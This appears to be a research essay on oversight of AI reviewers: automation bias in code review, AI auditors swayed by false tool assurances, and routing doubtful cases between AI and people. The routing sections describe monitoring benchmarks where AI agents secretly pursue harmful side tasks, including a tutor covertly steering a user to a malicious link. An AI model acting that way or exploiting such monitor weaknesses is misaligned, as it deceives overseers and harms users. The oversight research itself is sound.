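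Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, in two cases people did worse with an automated check than without one. The experiment also suggests that warning people about a reviewer's misses may make them look more without catching more, at least when they have other work to do. An employee with a long queue of replies is in a similar position.

In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who received an automated code review concentrated on the lines it had commented on. The issues that different developers found also overlapped more, so a team that relies on several reviewers to notice different things would lose some of that benefit. The automated review didn't save them any time.

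According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the developers in this experiment were experts, and those who had an AI-written review found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They didn't find fewer serious issues either, so this isn't evidence that the reviewer did harm. But a team that adopted the tool to catch serious bugs would have gained little from it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends that people inspect the code themselves before they open the automated review, which is one of several possible remedies that change how people receive a verdict.

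The other reason for a low *k* is that the errors a reviewer misses are often hard for people to catch too. Suppose 60 of the 100 bad replies contain plain mistakes and 40 contain subtle ones. The employee alone catches 54 of the plain mistakes and 6 of the subtle ones, for a total of 60. The reviewer catches every plain mistake and no subtle ones, so its recall is 0.6. The employee still reads as carefully as before and catches 6 of the remaining 40. That makes *k* 0.15, and both miss 34 bad replies.

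If the reviewer's misses had been no harder than other errors, the employee would have caught 60% of them and only 16 would have slipped through. Instead, 34 did, which is still better than the 40 the employee would have missed alone. The difficulty of the reviewer's misses can't by itself make the reviewer harmful, because a person who keeps checking as before still catches everything they used to catch, and the reviewer can only add to that. The result can be worse than the person working alone only if the reviewer also changes how the person checks. In this example, the whole benefit disappears if the employee relaxes enough to miss the 6 subtle mistakes.

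A low *k* on its own therefore doesn't show that anyone has become careless. To find out, the bank would need to give the same bad replies to employees who haven't seen a verdict and compare the results.

### Blind spots the two systems share

The reviewer's recall also depends on which system produced the errors. A reviewer that catches 80% of the mistakes in a standard test may catch far fewer of the bank assistant's if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. This is most likely when the same model does both jobs. If the assistant mistakes a late-payment charge for a transaction charge because the fee sheet has a confusing layout, a second copy of the model may well read the sheet the same way.

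Adding more reviewers has the same limitation. Two reviewers that each catch 80 of 100 errors will together miss only 4 if their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same 20, the second reviewer catches no additional errors, but its approval may still reassure the employee.

Using a different model as the reviewer can help catch mistakes peculiar to one model. Giving the reviewer a separate context that leaves out the first system's explanation can keep one that is persuasive but wrong from influencing the verdict. Neither measure supplies information that both systems lack, such as a fee that changed after the bank wrote its fee sheet.

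Software teams have a lot of this kind of information, because many of their conventions exist only in people's heads. In one example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, a human reviewer suggested changing how a program detected the environment it was running in, to match the existing code. The line under review was not necessarily wrong on its own. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI systems miss such context both when writing code and when reviewing it, particularly in old codebases that mix current and outdated patterns. In their survey, 32% said that missing project knowledge led to incorrect AI review comments at least half the time.

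Some developers run several AI reviewers, or the same one several times. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who did this rated it as very useful, although interviewees said that the extra passes sometimes found the same issues again. Many teams also write down their conventions for the AI to read, which can remove a blind spot shared by the producing system and the reviewer, or create one. If a team gives both systems the same instructions, as one interviewee's team wanted to do, the code will follow any mistake in those instructions and the reviewer will approve it.

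### AI auditors that accept a tool's assurances

An AI reviewer can also rely too much on another automated check. Many systems for finding security flaws run a scanning tool over the code and give its findings to a language model, which decides whether the code is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when the tool is wrong.

Researchers built an analyser for C and C++ code. For each risky operation in a function, it notes which safety checks protect the operation and which are missing. They then asked AI models to audit pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed, while they varied the notes. Some notes were true, and others contained a false assurance that a missing check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where the code contained no check. The study covered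 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

False assurances reduced accuracy. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations and 64% when it had false assurances about them. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven other models, four of which lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The DeepSeek model even cleared more of the fixed functions with false alarms than with true notes, 79% compared with 67%. Its answers suggest that this was because an alarm led it to search for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found.

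The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, so an inability to do so can't explain most of the gap. During an ordinary audit, it often didn't check. The students who didn't look at their gauges when the aid gave no prompt made a similar pattern of errors, though the causes may differ.

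Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its detection of flaws by 18 points on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose this wording. On new functions, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate call worked better, raising detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on a new set of 300 pairs without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. For Alibaba's Qwen Plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could also have been due to chance.

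Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed the models single functions without the surrounding code, so real scanning tools may mislead models more or less than these notes did. The size of the effect also varied. On the fresh set, the DeepSeek model scored only 6 points lower with false assurances than with true notes, too small a difference to rule out chance. But six of the seven models in the repeat test were swayed more by false assurances than by false alarms, so buying a reviewer from another company wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Separating the check from the judgment looks more promising.

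The scanning tool wrongly reports that a check exists, the AI reviewer accepts the report, and the person who reads the reviewer's verdict checks less carefully because the reviewer found nothing. One mistake then gets through three layers that appear independent. The tool barely helped the reviewer even when it was right, since giving the models all of its true notes changed accuracy by about 2 points, which was within chance.

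### What happened when one company automated code review

These experiments ran for short periods under controlled conditions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within a year with the help of AI.

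The company met its target, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

Reviewers' workload rose at the same time, so the drop in human review isn't clear evidence of automation bias on a large scale. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, which roughly doubled each reviewer's load. The share of code that people reviewed would probably have fallen even without an AI reviewer.

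The figures for individual reviewers fit this explanation fairly well. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Across the company, the study found that the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The total amount of careful reviewing doesn't seem to have fallen. Each person did about as much as before, but there were many more pull requests, so it covered a smaller share of them.

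A silent approval is also ambiguous because, like the bank's records, it doesn't show whether the reviewer read the work or rubber-stamped it. And some of the change came from company policy rather than from reviewers paying less attention. Late in the period, managers began replacing human review of some pull requests with AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues didn't set out to separate these causes. To do that, a company could hide the AI's comments from a random half of its reviewers, give both halves the same amount of work and compare how many known errors they catch.

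The study found no sign that quality suddenly fell. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers opened more bug fixes in the weeks after merging AI-written code, but not disproportionately, because they were busier in general and also opened more new features.

This is evidence against the worst fears about automated review. If the company had been far below the break-even recall, with AI reviewers missing most errors and people no longer catching them, reverts would probably have risen. But reverts leave out defects that developers fix without undoing the original change, security flaws that nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a problem before reverting the change, and people were reading less of the code. He and colleagues say that they can't rule out harm to quality.

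The case is also favourable. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, had many new codebases and pushed hard for its developers to adopt AI. A bank with older software and fewer reviewers might see a different result.

### What reviewers say about their own checking

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about this in interviews and a survey. Of those who answered questions about AI review, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Many of these reviewers therefore know that the tool misses things and doubt that they are making up for it.

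In the same survey, 78% still said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. The two answers can both be true. The students in the flight experiment also did better overall with the aid, even though they missed far more of the events it failed to announce.

The volume of code to review also makes it hard to tell whether an automated check makes people check less. Compared with the time before AI-written code, 47% of respondents said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Respondents also felt more pressure to review quickly. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to it. Someone who skims a pull request at the end of a long day may be relying on the AI reviewer or may just be tired, as people also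 get when an AI agent keeps asking for permission to act.

Respondents can report that they worry, but they can't count errors they never noticed, so 46% is not an estimate of *k*. Only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and developers with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey adds to the study by He and colleagues by showing that many reviewers see the problem themselves. The developers had strategies they found helpful for the other main difficulties of AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but not for over-reliance.

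The interviews also suggest that people who submit code may check it less. One developer complained that colleagues send out whatever an AI agent has written and expect others to check it. Those colleagues then rely on the reviewers, who may in turn rely on the AI reviewer. But another interviewee said that some people who submit code discount an AI review because no human did it, which is under-reliance.

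Over a longer period, automated review could also change how well people check when they work alone. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from what software practitioners have written. In this theory, automated review makes human review shallower, so developers get less of the practice that teaches them the code and makes them better reviewers. Some practitioners say instead that reviewing AI-written code has made them better at spotting subtle bugs. Both claims rest on opinions rather than measurements. If automated review does weaken people's skill, *h* falls as well as *k*, and an automated reviewer can reach the break-even point without improving, because people have become worse at finding errors without it. To find out whether this is happening, an organisation would have to keep testing what its people still understand.

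## Dividing cases between the reviewer and a person

If people read replies less carefully once an automated reviewer has passed them, an organisation can stop asking people to read those replies. Under this arrangement, the fourth degree of authority, the reviewer decides the cases where it is confident and a person decides the rest. At the bank, the employee would no longer skim thousands of replies that are almost certainly fine, and could read the doubtful ones carefully. Whether this division works better than leaving everything to the reviewer depends on which cases reach the employee and how well the employee judges them.

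To set up the division, the bank needs several hundred past replies that experts have carefully labelled as good or bad, along with an ordinary employee's decision on each. It sets some aside for the last step and uses the rest for calibration.

1. **Get a confidence score for each verdict.** The bank can ask the reviewer to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. If 16 runs out of 20 pass a reply, the score is 80%.
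2. **Calibrate the scores.** If the reviewer was right about only 75% of the replies where it stated 90% confidence, the bank treats a future 90% as 75%. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the labelled cases. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises.
3. **Choose a threshold.** The bank tries each possible value on the labelled replies and keeps the one with the best combined result.
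4. **Route each new reply.** Above the threshold, the reviewer's verdict takes effect. Below it, the employee decides.
5. **Measure the result on the replies set aside.** The bank picked the threshold to suit the other replies, so results on those would look too good.

### When the division improves accuracy

Let *s* be the share of cases that go to a person, *R*(kept) the reviewer's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *H*(sent) the person's accuracy on the cases sent on. Then

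total accuracy = (1 − *s*)·*R*(kept) + *s*·*H*(sent).

If the reviewer decided everything, the last term would be *s*·*R*(sent), where *R*(sent) is the reviewer's own accuracy on the cases it would otherwise have sent on. Subtracting one total from the other gives

gain over the reviewer alone = *s*·(*H*(sent) − *R*(sent)).

The division therefore helps only if people beat the reviewer on the cases they receive. Their accuracy on other cases doesn't matter. Suppose the bank tests the arrangement on 1,000 difficult replies, and the reviewer keeps 800 of them:

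| | 800 kept | 200 sent on | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer would get right | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Employee would get right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Correct with the division | 760 | 150 | 910 |

The employee is much less accurate than the reviewer overall, yet dividing the cases between them adds ten correct decisions. If the employee got only 130 of the 200 right, dividing the cases would instead lose ten correct decisions. That could easily happen, because replies that confuse the reviewer may well confuse the employee too.

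The ten extra correct decisions are a net figure. The employee might correct 30 of the reviewer's mistakes and reverse 20 of its correct verdicts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of all cases that only the person gets right, and the risk as the share that only the AI gets right. A perfect division of cases would reach the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. If the person and the AI are equally accurate but fail on the same cases, the opportunity is zero, so the bank can't tell from their separate accuracy figures whether dividing the work is worthwhile.

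The formula also shows how to set the threshold. If a calibrated reviewer is 70% confident in its verdict on a reply, the bank should send the reply to the employee only if the employee judges more than 70% of similar replies correctly. If the bank sets the threshold at 80% because the employee is right 80% of the time overall, it could send the employee replies that the reviewer would have judged better.

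### Counting the cost of a person's time

A small gain in accuracy may not be worth an employee's time. Let *c* be the reviewer's calibrated confidence in a case, *q* the person's accuracy on similar cases, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *t* the cost of the person's time. Sending the case on reduces the chance of a wrong decision by *q* − *c*, so it is worthwhile when

(*q* − *c*)·*L* > *t*.

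If a check costs $1 and a wrong decision costs $50, the check saves money only if the employee is more than two percentage points more accurate than the reviewer. If a wrong decision costs $5, the difference has to be more than 20 points.

Letting a bad reply through usually costs more than blocking a good one. Suppose that a wrong fee costs the bank $100, a needlessly blocked reply costs $10 and a check still costs $1. Assume for simplicity that the employee is always right. If the chance that a reply is bad is *p*, the expected cost is $100·*p* for passing it automatically and $10·(1 − *p*) for blocking it automatically. A check is worthwhile when both figures exceed $1, so *p* must be between 1% and 90%.

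The reviewer should therefore need at least 99% confidence to pass a reply without a check, but only 90% to block one. A single threshold of 90% for both verdicts would let through many replies that an employee should have checked. Because real employees make mistakes, the range in which a check is worthwhile is somewhat narrower than these thresholds suggest. The cost and quality of a check also depend on how many the employee has to do, so a bank that doubles the queue can't assume that *q* will stay the same.

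### How often combinations beat the better party

In most experiments, people and AI working together haven't done better than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference. A combination that did worse than the better party could still have done better than the weaker one.

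The losses from combining people and AI were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, or when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy fell when people who were worse at the task had the final say.

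Those people could overrule the AI even where it was better than they were. Dividing the cases is meant to prevent this by giving people only the cases they judge better than the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues covered many kinds of combination, all with AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so their average is weak evidence about whether a well-chosen division would work with newer models.

### A test of routing by confidence

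Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested dividing cases between AI and people on 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and factual questions that needed a web search. For the 306 items from three of the sources, people had to judge from a conversation or task record whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. These items are the closest to reviewing AI output, since in the others the AI and the people were only answering questions.

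The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence, and the researchers used its most common answer. They recruited the 420 raters from the public through Prolific, an online platform. Raters could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on those tools. At least three people answered each item, and the researchers used the majority answer.

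Xu and colleagues dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of it right, which left almost nothing for people to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested the results on the other 952. They tried several routing rules:

- use the AI's answer if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the people's;
- use the people's answer only if the AI's confidence is low and the people's own confidence is high;
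- use whichever answer has the higher confidence;
- use the people's answer only if the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than theirs.

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, and people alone on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The study was far too small to tell whether a gain this small was real. The AI's answer was final on at least 93% of the items, so people had little chance to change the result.

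People were right and the AI wrong on 85 items, or 8.9% of the total. A router that always picked a correct answer when either gave one would therefore have done much better, reaching 77.8% accuracy. The rules sent only 9 of those 85 items to people.

### Why confidence missed the cases that people could correct

The AI's average confidence, after calibration, varied with who got the item right:

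| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only the people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

A router has to find the 85 items in the third row. The AI was least confident about items that people also got wrong, and sending those to a person takes time without correcting anything. A threshold high enough to include most of the 85 also includes many of the 266 items where people would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even when Xu and colleagues used the test answers to choose the best single threshold, it reached only 69.5%.

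The AI's confidence was least useful when the task was to spot suspicious behaviour. The AI was right on about 77% of those items, but its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration can't fix this. A reviewer that gives every conversation a confidence score of 77% and is right 77% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use its scores to choose which conversations to send to a person. The bank would also need to check how well the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. In the study, 28 of the 85 items that only people got right were in the three sources on suspicious behaviour, though those sources made up less than a fifth of the test. On SHADE-Arena, where AI agents secretly pursue a harmful side task, perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, but the best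 routing rules for the full test didn't raise it at all.

Routing by confidence worked better for factual questions. On questions that needed a web search, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, and the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar gain, from 87.7% to 89.3%. An organisation would therefore have to test routing on its own kind of output. A reviewer's success at catching wrong fees wouldn't show that it refers the right cases to a person when an agent is misbehaving.

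### Helping people with the doubtful cases

The two ways to increase the gain are to route cases better and to make people more accurate on the cases they receive. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help for people on 122 items where the AI had low confidence.

The first was to show people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could have been chance. On those items, people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

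This kind of help is less valuable to a router than the ten-point rise suggests. If people do better mainly by accepting the AI's correct answers, the organisation could have got those answers from the AI alone. When Xu and colleagues combined three people's answers by majority vote, the rise was only from 35.2% to 38.5%. On the full test, the best routing rule reached 69.3% with or without the suggestions.

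The second kind of help split each item into smaller questions. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, asked people for the others, and combined the answers into a final one. The average item had about nine parts, and one in five went to people. Compared with people working without help, this raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on factual questions and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. These figures are rough because they come from 20 and 16 items. On the long stories, the AI answered nearly all the parts itself, and the AI working alone was also right 62.5% of the time.

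Splitting the task worked badly when the answer depended on seeing the whole. This method got only 1 of 12 graduate-level science questions right, while people without help got half right. On suspicious behaviour, it got all 17 items wrong, while people without help got 9 right. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The AI that split the task produced ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person who answered all ten correctly would still have missed the problem.

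A bank that splits up its checks could make the same mistake. If the employee were asked only to confirm that 23.99% appears on the fee sheet and that the sheet is for the right product, they would answer both questions correctly and the late-payment mix-up would remain. At least one check has to cover whether the reply answers the customer's question correctly.

### A larger test with more evenly matched judges

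GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the people, so people could help in only a few cases. The follow-up by Shi and colleagues, an overlapping team, gave dividing the cases a better chance of improving accuracy by choosing tasks on which both people and the model made mistakes. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, all related to overseeing AI. The 416 raters were right on 62.5% of items by majority vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Claude was wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

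Practical routing fell far short of perfect routing. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, and compared each with the better of the AI and the people on that dataset. On average, the combinations did 0.3 points worse, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each after seeing the test results. When they pooled all the test items, pairing Sonnet with unassisted people raised accuracy from 67.0% to at most 68.0%. That gain was statistically significant, but perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

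Some routers hardly divided the work. One rule for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 items where people could have corrected the AI. On questions about whether a household robot should carry out an unsafe task, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. A rule that treated agreement between runs as confidence therefore kept 39 wrong answers that people would have corrected.

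Cases can also be routed by type. In the earlier study, people were good at noticing an assistant coaxing personal information out of someone, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written rules and had a language model use them to decide who should answer each item. Averaged across the datasets, accuracy was about a percentage point lower than with the AI alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. The rules helped on one set of deceptive statements and hurt on questions about culture, so patterns from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

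These results are disappointing for routing, but the people still had something to add. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78% or more for either model paired with people. A less accurate person can therefore be a better partner for a reviewer than a more accurate second model, provided the organisation can tell when to listen to the person.

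Help from AI seems to reduce this advantage. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items that it got right. The researchers couldn't confirm that they had assigned raters at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a bank that monitored only that figure wouldn't notice that its employees were correcting fewer of the reviewer's mistakes.

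### Guaranteeing a rate of agreement

An organisation may want a guarantee that the verdicts it applies automatically will rarely be wrong, rather than the highest possible accuracy. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a way to choose a threshold that provides such a guarantee. The AI judge picks the better of two pieces of text, and the guarantee covers how often people would agree with its choice.

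The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement. The method then starts from a very high confidence threshold, so that only the judge's most confident verdicts are kept, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements among the kept verdicts in a labelled sample and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit passes 10%.

The upper limit depends on how many cases there are. If people disagree with 5 of 100 kept verdicts, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 9%. With 25 disagreements in 500, the upper limit is about 6.5%. The resulting guarantee is

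P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *λ* is the threshold and *α* is the tolerated rate of disagreement. It holds with probability of at least 1 − *δ*, because an unlucky labelled sample can still produce a bad threshold. Jung and colleagues set *δ* at 10% and used about 500 labelled cases. To get better confidence scores, they had the judge imitate several human annotators, using examples of each one's judgments, and measured how far the imitations agreed.

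They repeated the test 1,000 times with different samples. On pairs of summaries, with a 90% target, the method met the target in 90.8% of trials and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. Accepting every verdict in which GPT-4 had at least 90% confidence, without calibration, covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials. A bank that trusted its reviewer's uncalibrated scores could therefore automate far more cases than it should.

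The method starts with a cheap model and escalates to more expensive ones when it isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the method gives no verdict. A bank that wanted every summary judged would have to give the remaining 44% to people, and the guarantee doesn't cover their decisions. Those cases are also likely to be the contentious ones. In a test on chatbot answers, agreement among human annotators was 81.5% on cases where the method gave no verdict and 90.2% on the others.

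The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A bank's new cases might differ more from its labelled ones if it changed its fees or its customers learned how to trick the assistant.

Agreement is also a poor target when bad outputs are rare, because a reviewer that passed everything would meet it. The bank would instead need a guarantee about the miss rate, the share of bad replies that the reviewer passes, and it can only calculate that from bad replies. If one reply in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 bad replies, so the bank would have to collect them deliberately.

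The method offers some protection even when confidence is uninformative, as it was for suspicious behaviour. If a reviewer is right 77% of the time at every level of confidence, no threshold will raise its agreement to 90%. The method would then return almost no verdicts, and people would have to decide nearly every case. That takes a lot of people's time, but it is better than automating decisions based on a meaningless score.

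Later methods aim to leave fewer cases undecided. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. If the two results conflict, the confidence score falls. With the same limit on errors, this method accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler ones. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it limits the error rate only on average over possible labelled samples. An organisation with an unlucky sample could therefore exceed the limit.

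*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's higher confidence becomes a less reliable sign of agreement as the number of candidate answers grows from 5 to 20. Their method first shortlists answers that probably include the one people would prefer, then picks one only if the judge is confident enough. If each stage works at least 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 95% × 95%, or about 90%.

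*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which an uncertain judge looks for more evidence. The judge withholds its verdict only if it is still unsure. At the bank, the reviewer could check the live fee database before referring a reply to the employee. The employee would then see fewer replies, but a larger share of them would be ones that no available document could settle.

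## What the reviewer should show the person who decides

When the bank sends a doubtful reply to the employee, it also has to choose how much, if any, of the automated reviewer's work to show with it. The reviewer may have searched for documents, picked out passages, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. In experiments, people who saw different parts of the same AI's work made different mistakes, and showing them everything did not give the best results.

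### What a screen can reveal

Take the reply that gives 23.99% as the charge for a credit card transaction. The reviewer could show the employee any of six things:

| Display | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | They save the employee from hunting for the fee sheet and other pages about card charges. | The right page may be missing, and a long list takes time to read. |
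| Quoted evidence | It puts the fee sheet's line about late payments next to the draft. | A quotation can be exact but out of date, or omit the words that change its meaning. |
| Reasoning | It points out that the customer asked about transactions and 23.99% is for late payments. | A fluent argument can make a wrong conclusion look well checked. |
| Verdict | It lets the employee deal with a plain mistake in seconds. | The employee may accept it and read nothing else. |
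| Confidence score | A low score warns that the reviewer is close to guessing. | A high score on a wrong verdict discourages checking. |
| Two opposed cases | The employee sees the best argument for sending the reply and the best one for blocking it. | The weaker case gets equal space, and there is twice as much to read. |

Employees who see only search results and quotations have to draw their own conclusion. Showing them the reviewer's reasoning and verdict gives them one, which saves effort when it is right but does damage when it is wrong. To compare screens, the bank therefore has to measure results separately for cases where the reviewer was right and cases where it was wrong.

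### Checking 1,918 sentences

The most detailed comparison comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The automated reviewer was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted runs, the researchers took the most common verdict as final and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

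The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also had 475 people, recruited through Prolific, check the sentences by searching the web themselves. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

The order reversed on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences, and the AI the other 1,638, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, and their majority vote on the 280 was right 84.5% of the time. The counts below come from the published percentages, so rounding can shift them by one or two:

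| | AI decides everything | People decide the 280 unaided | People decide the 280 with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of the 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Correct out of the 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| Total correct | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |
| Published accuracy | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

People took 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI, which adds about 1.6 points to overall accuracy. This beats what routing by confidence achieved across more varied tasks, partly because this AI's confidence predicted its mistakes fairly well. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

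The 91.3% needs more caution because the later round was open to people who had taken part before, so many of them had practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice, rather than evidence, may explain part of the 13-point rise in people's accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 71.3% to 84.5%. A fairer test compares people who worked at the same time.

### Comparing the displays

For that test, Jain and colleagues divided the raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different selections from the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to all the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a debate, with the AI's full argument that the sentence was accurate shown next to its full argument that the sentence was inaccurate.

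The results below are for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 71.3% in the top row matches the earlier majority-vote figure only by coincidence.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
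| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row, but Jain and colleagues report that the fall from the unaided level was statistically significant.

Search results with evidence were the only display that clearly improved overall accuracy. They raised raters' accuracy by eight points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw them did slightly better than unaided raters, but the difference could have been chance. The AI quoted web pages word for word, so the quotations could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

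Adding reasoning and a verdict gave the largest gain where the AI was right, about 15 points, and the largest loss where it was wrong, about 16 points. The gain and loss nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences.

Would the fuller display be better if the AI were right more often? Let *a* be the share of cases where it is right, and suppose that people's accuracy within each column stays the same. Then

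accuracy with evidence = 79.3·*a* + 64.0·(1 − *a*)

accuracy with reasoning and a verdict = 86·*a* + 45·(1 − *a*)

When *a* passes about 74%, an individual rater is more accurate with the fuller display, which shows the reasoning and verdict, than with evidence alone. But once *a* passes about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than a person using either display, so the fuller display is the most accurate option only in the narrow range between those figures. The calculation is rough, since people might well behave differently with easier sentences, but it suggests why a display that suits one set of cases can be wrong for another.

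Where the AI was wrong, showing raters its verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered their accuracy, while showing the verdict alone, without reasoning or evidence, did not. This is slightly surprising because confidence was at most 62% on all of these sentences, and raters could see that it was low. The two displays may not differ much, but the score at least didn't protect raters as a designer might expect. The assisted screens also carried a warning that the AI's output could be misleading, and raters still followed its wrong conclusions.

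The debate reduced over-reliance in that raters did no worse where the AI's own verdict was wrong. But they also did no better where it was right, so they may have ignored the debate. This is weak evidence against debate in general, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and raters had about twice as much text to read as in the next longest display.

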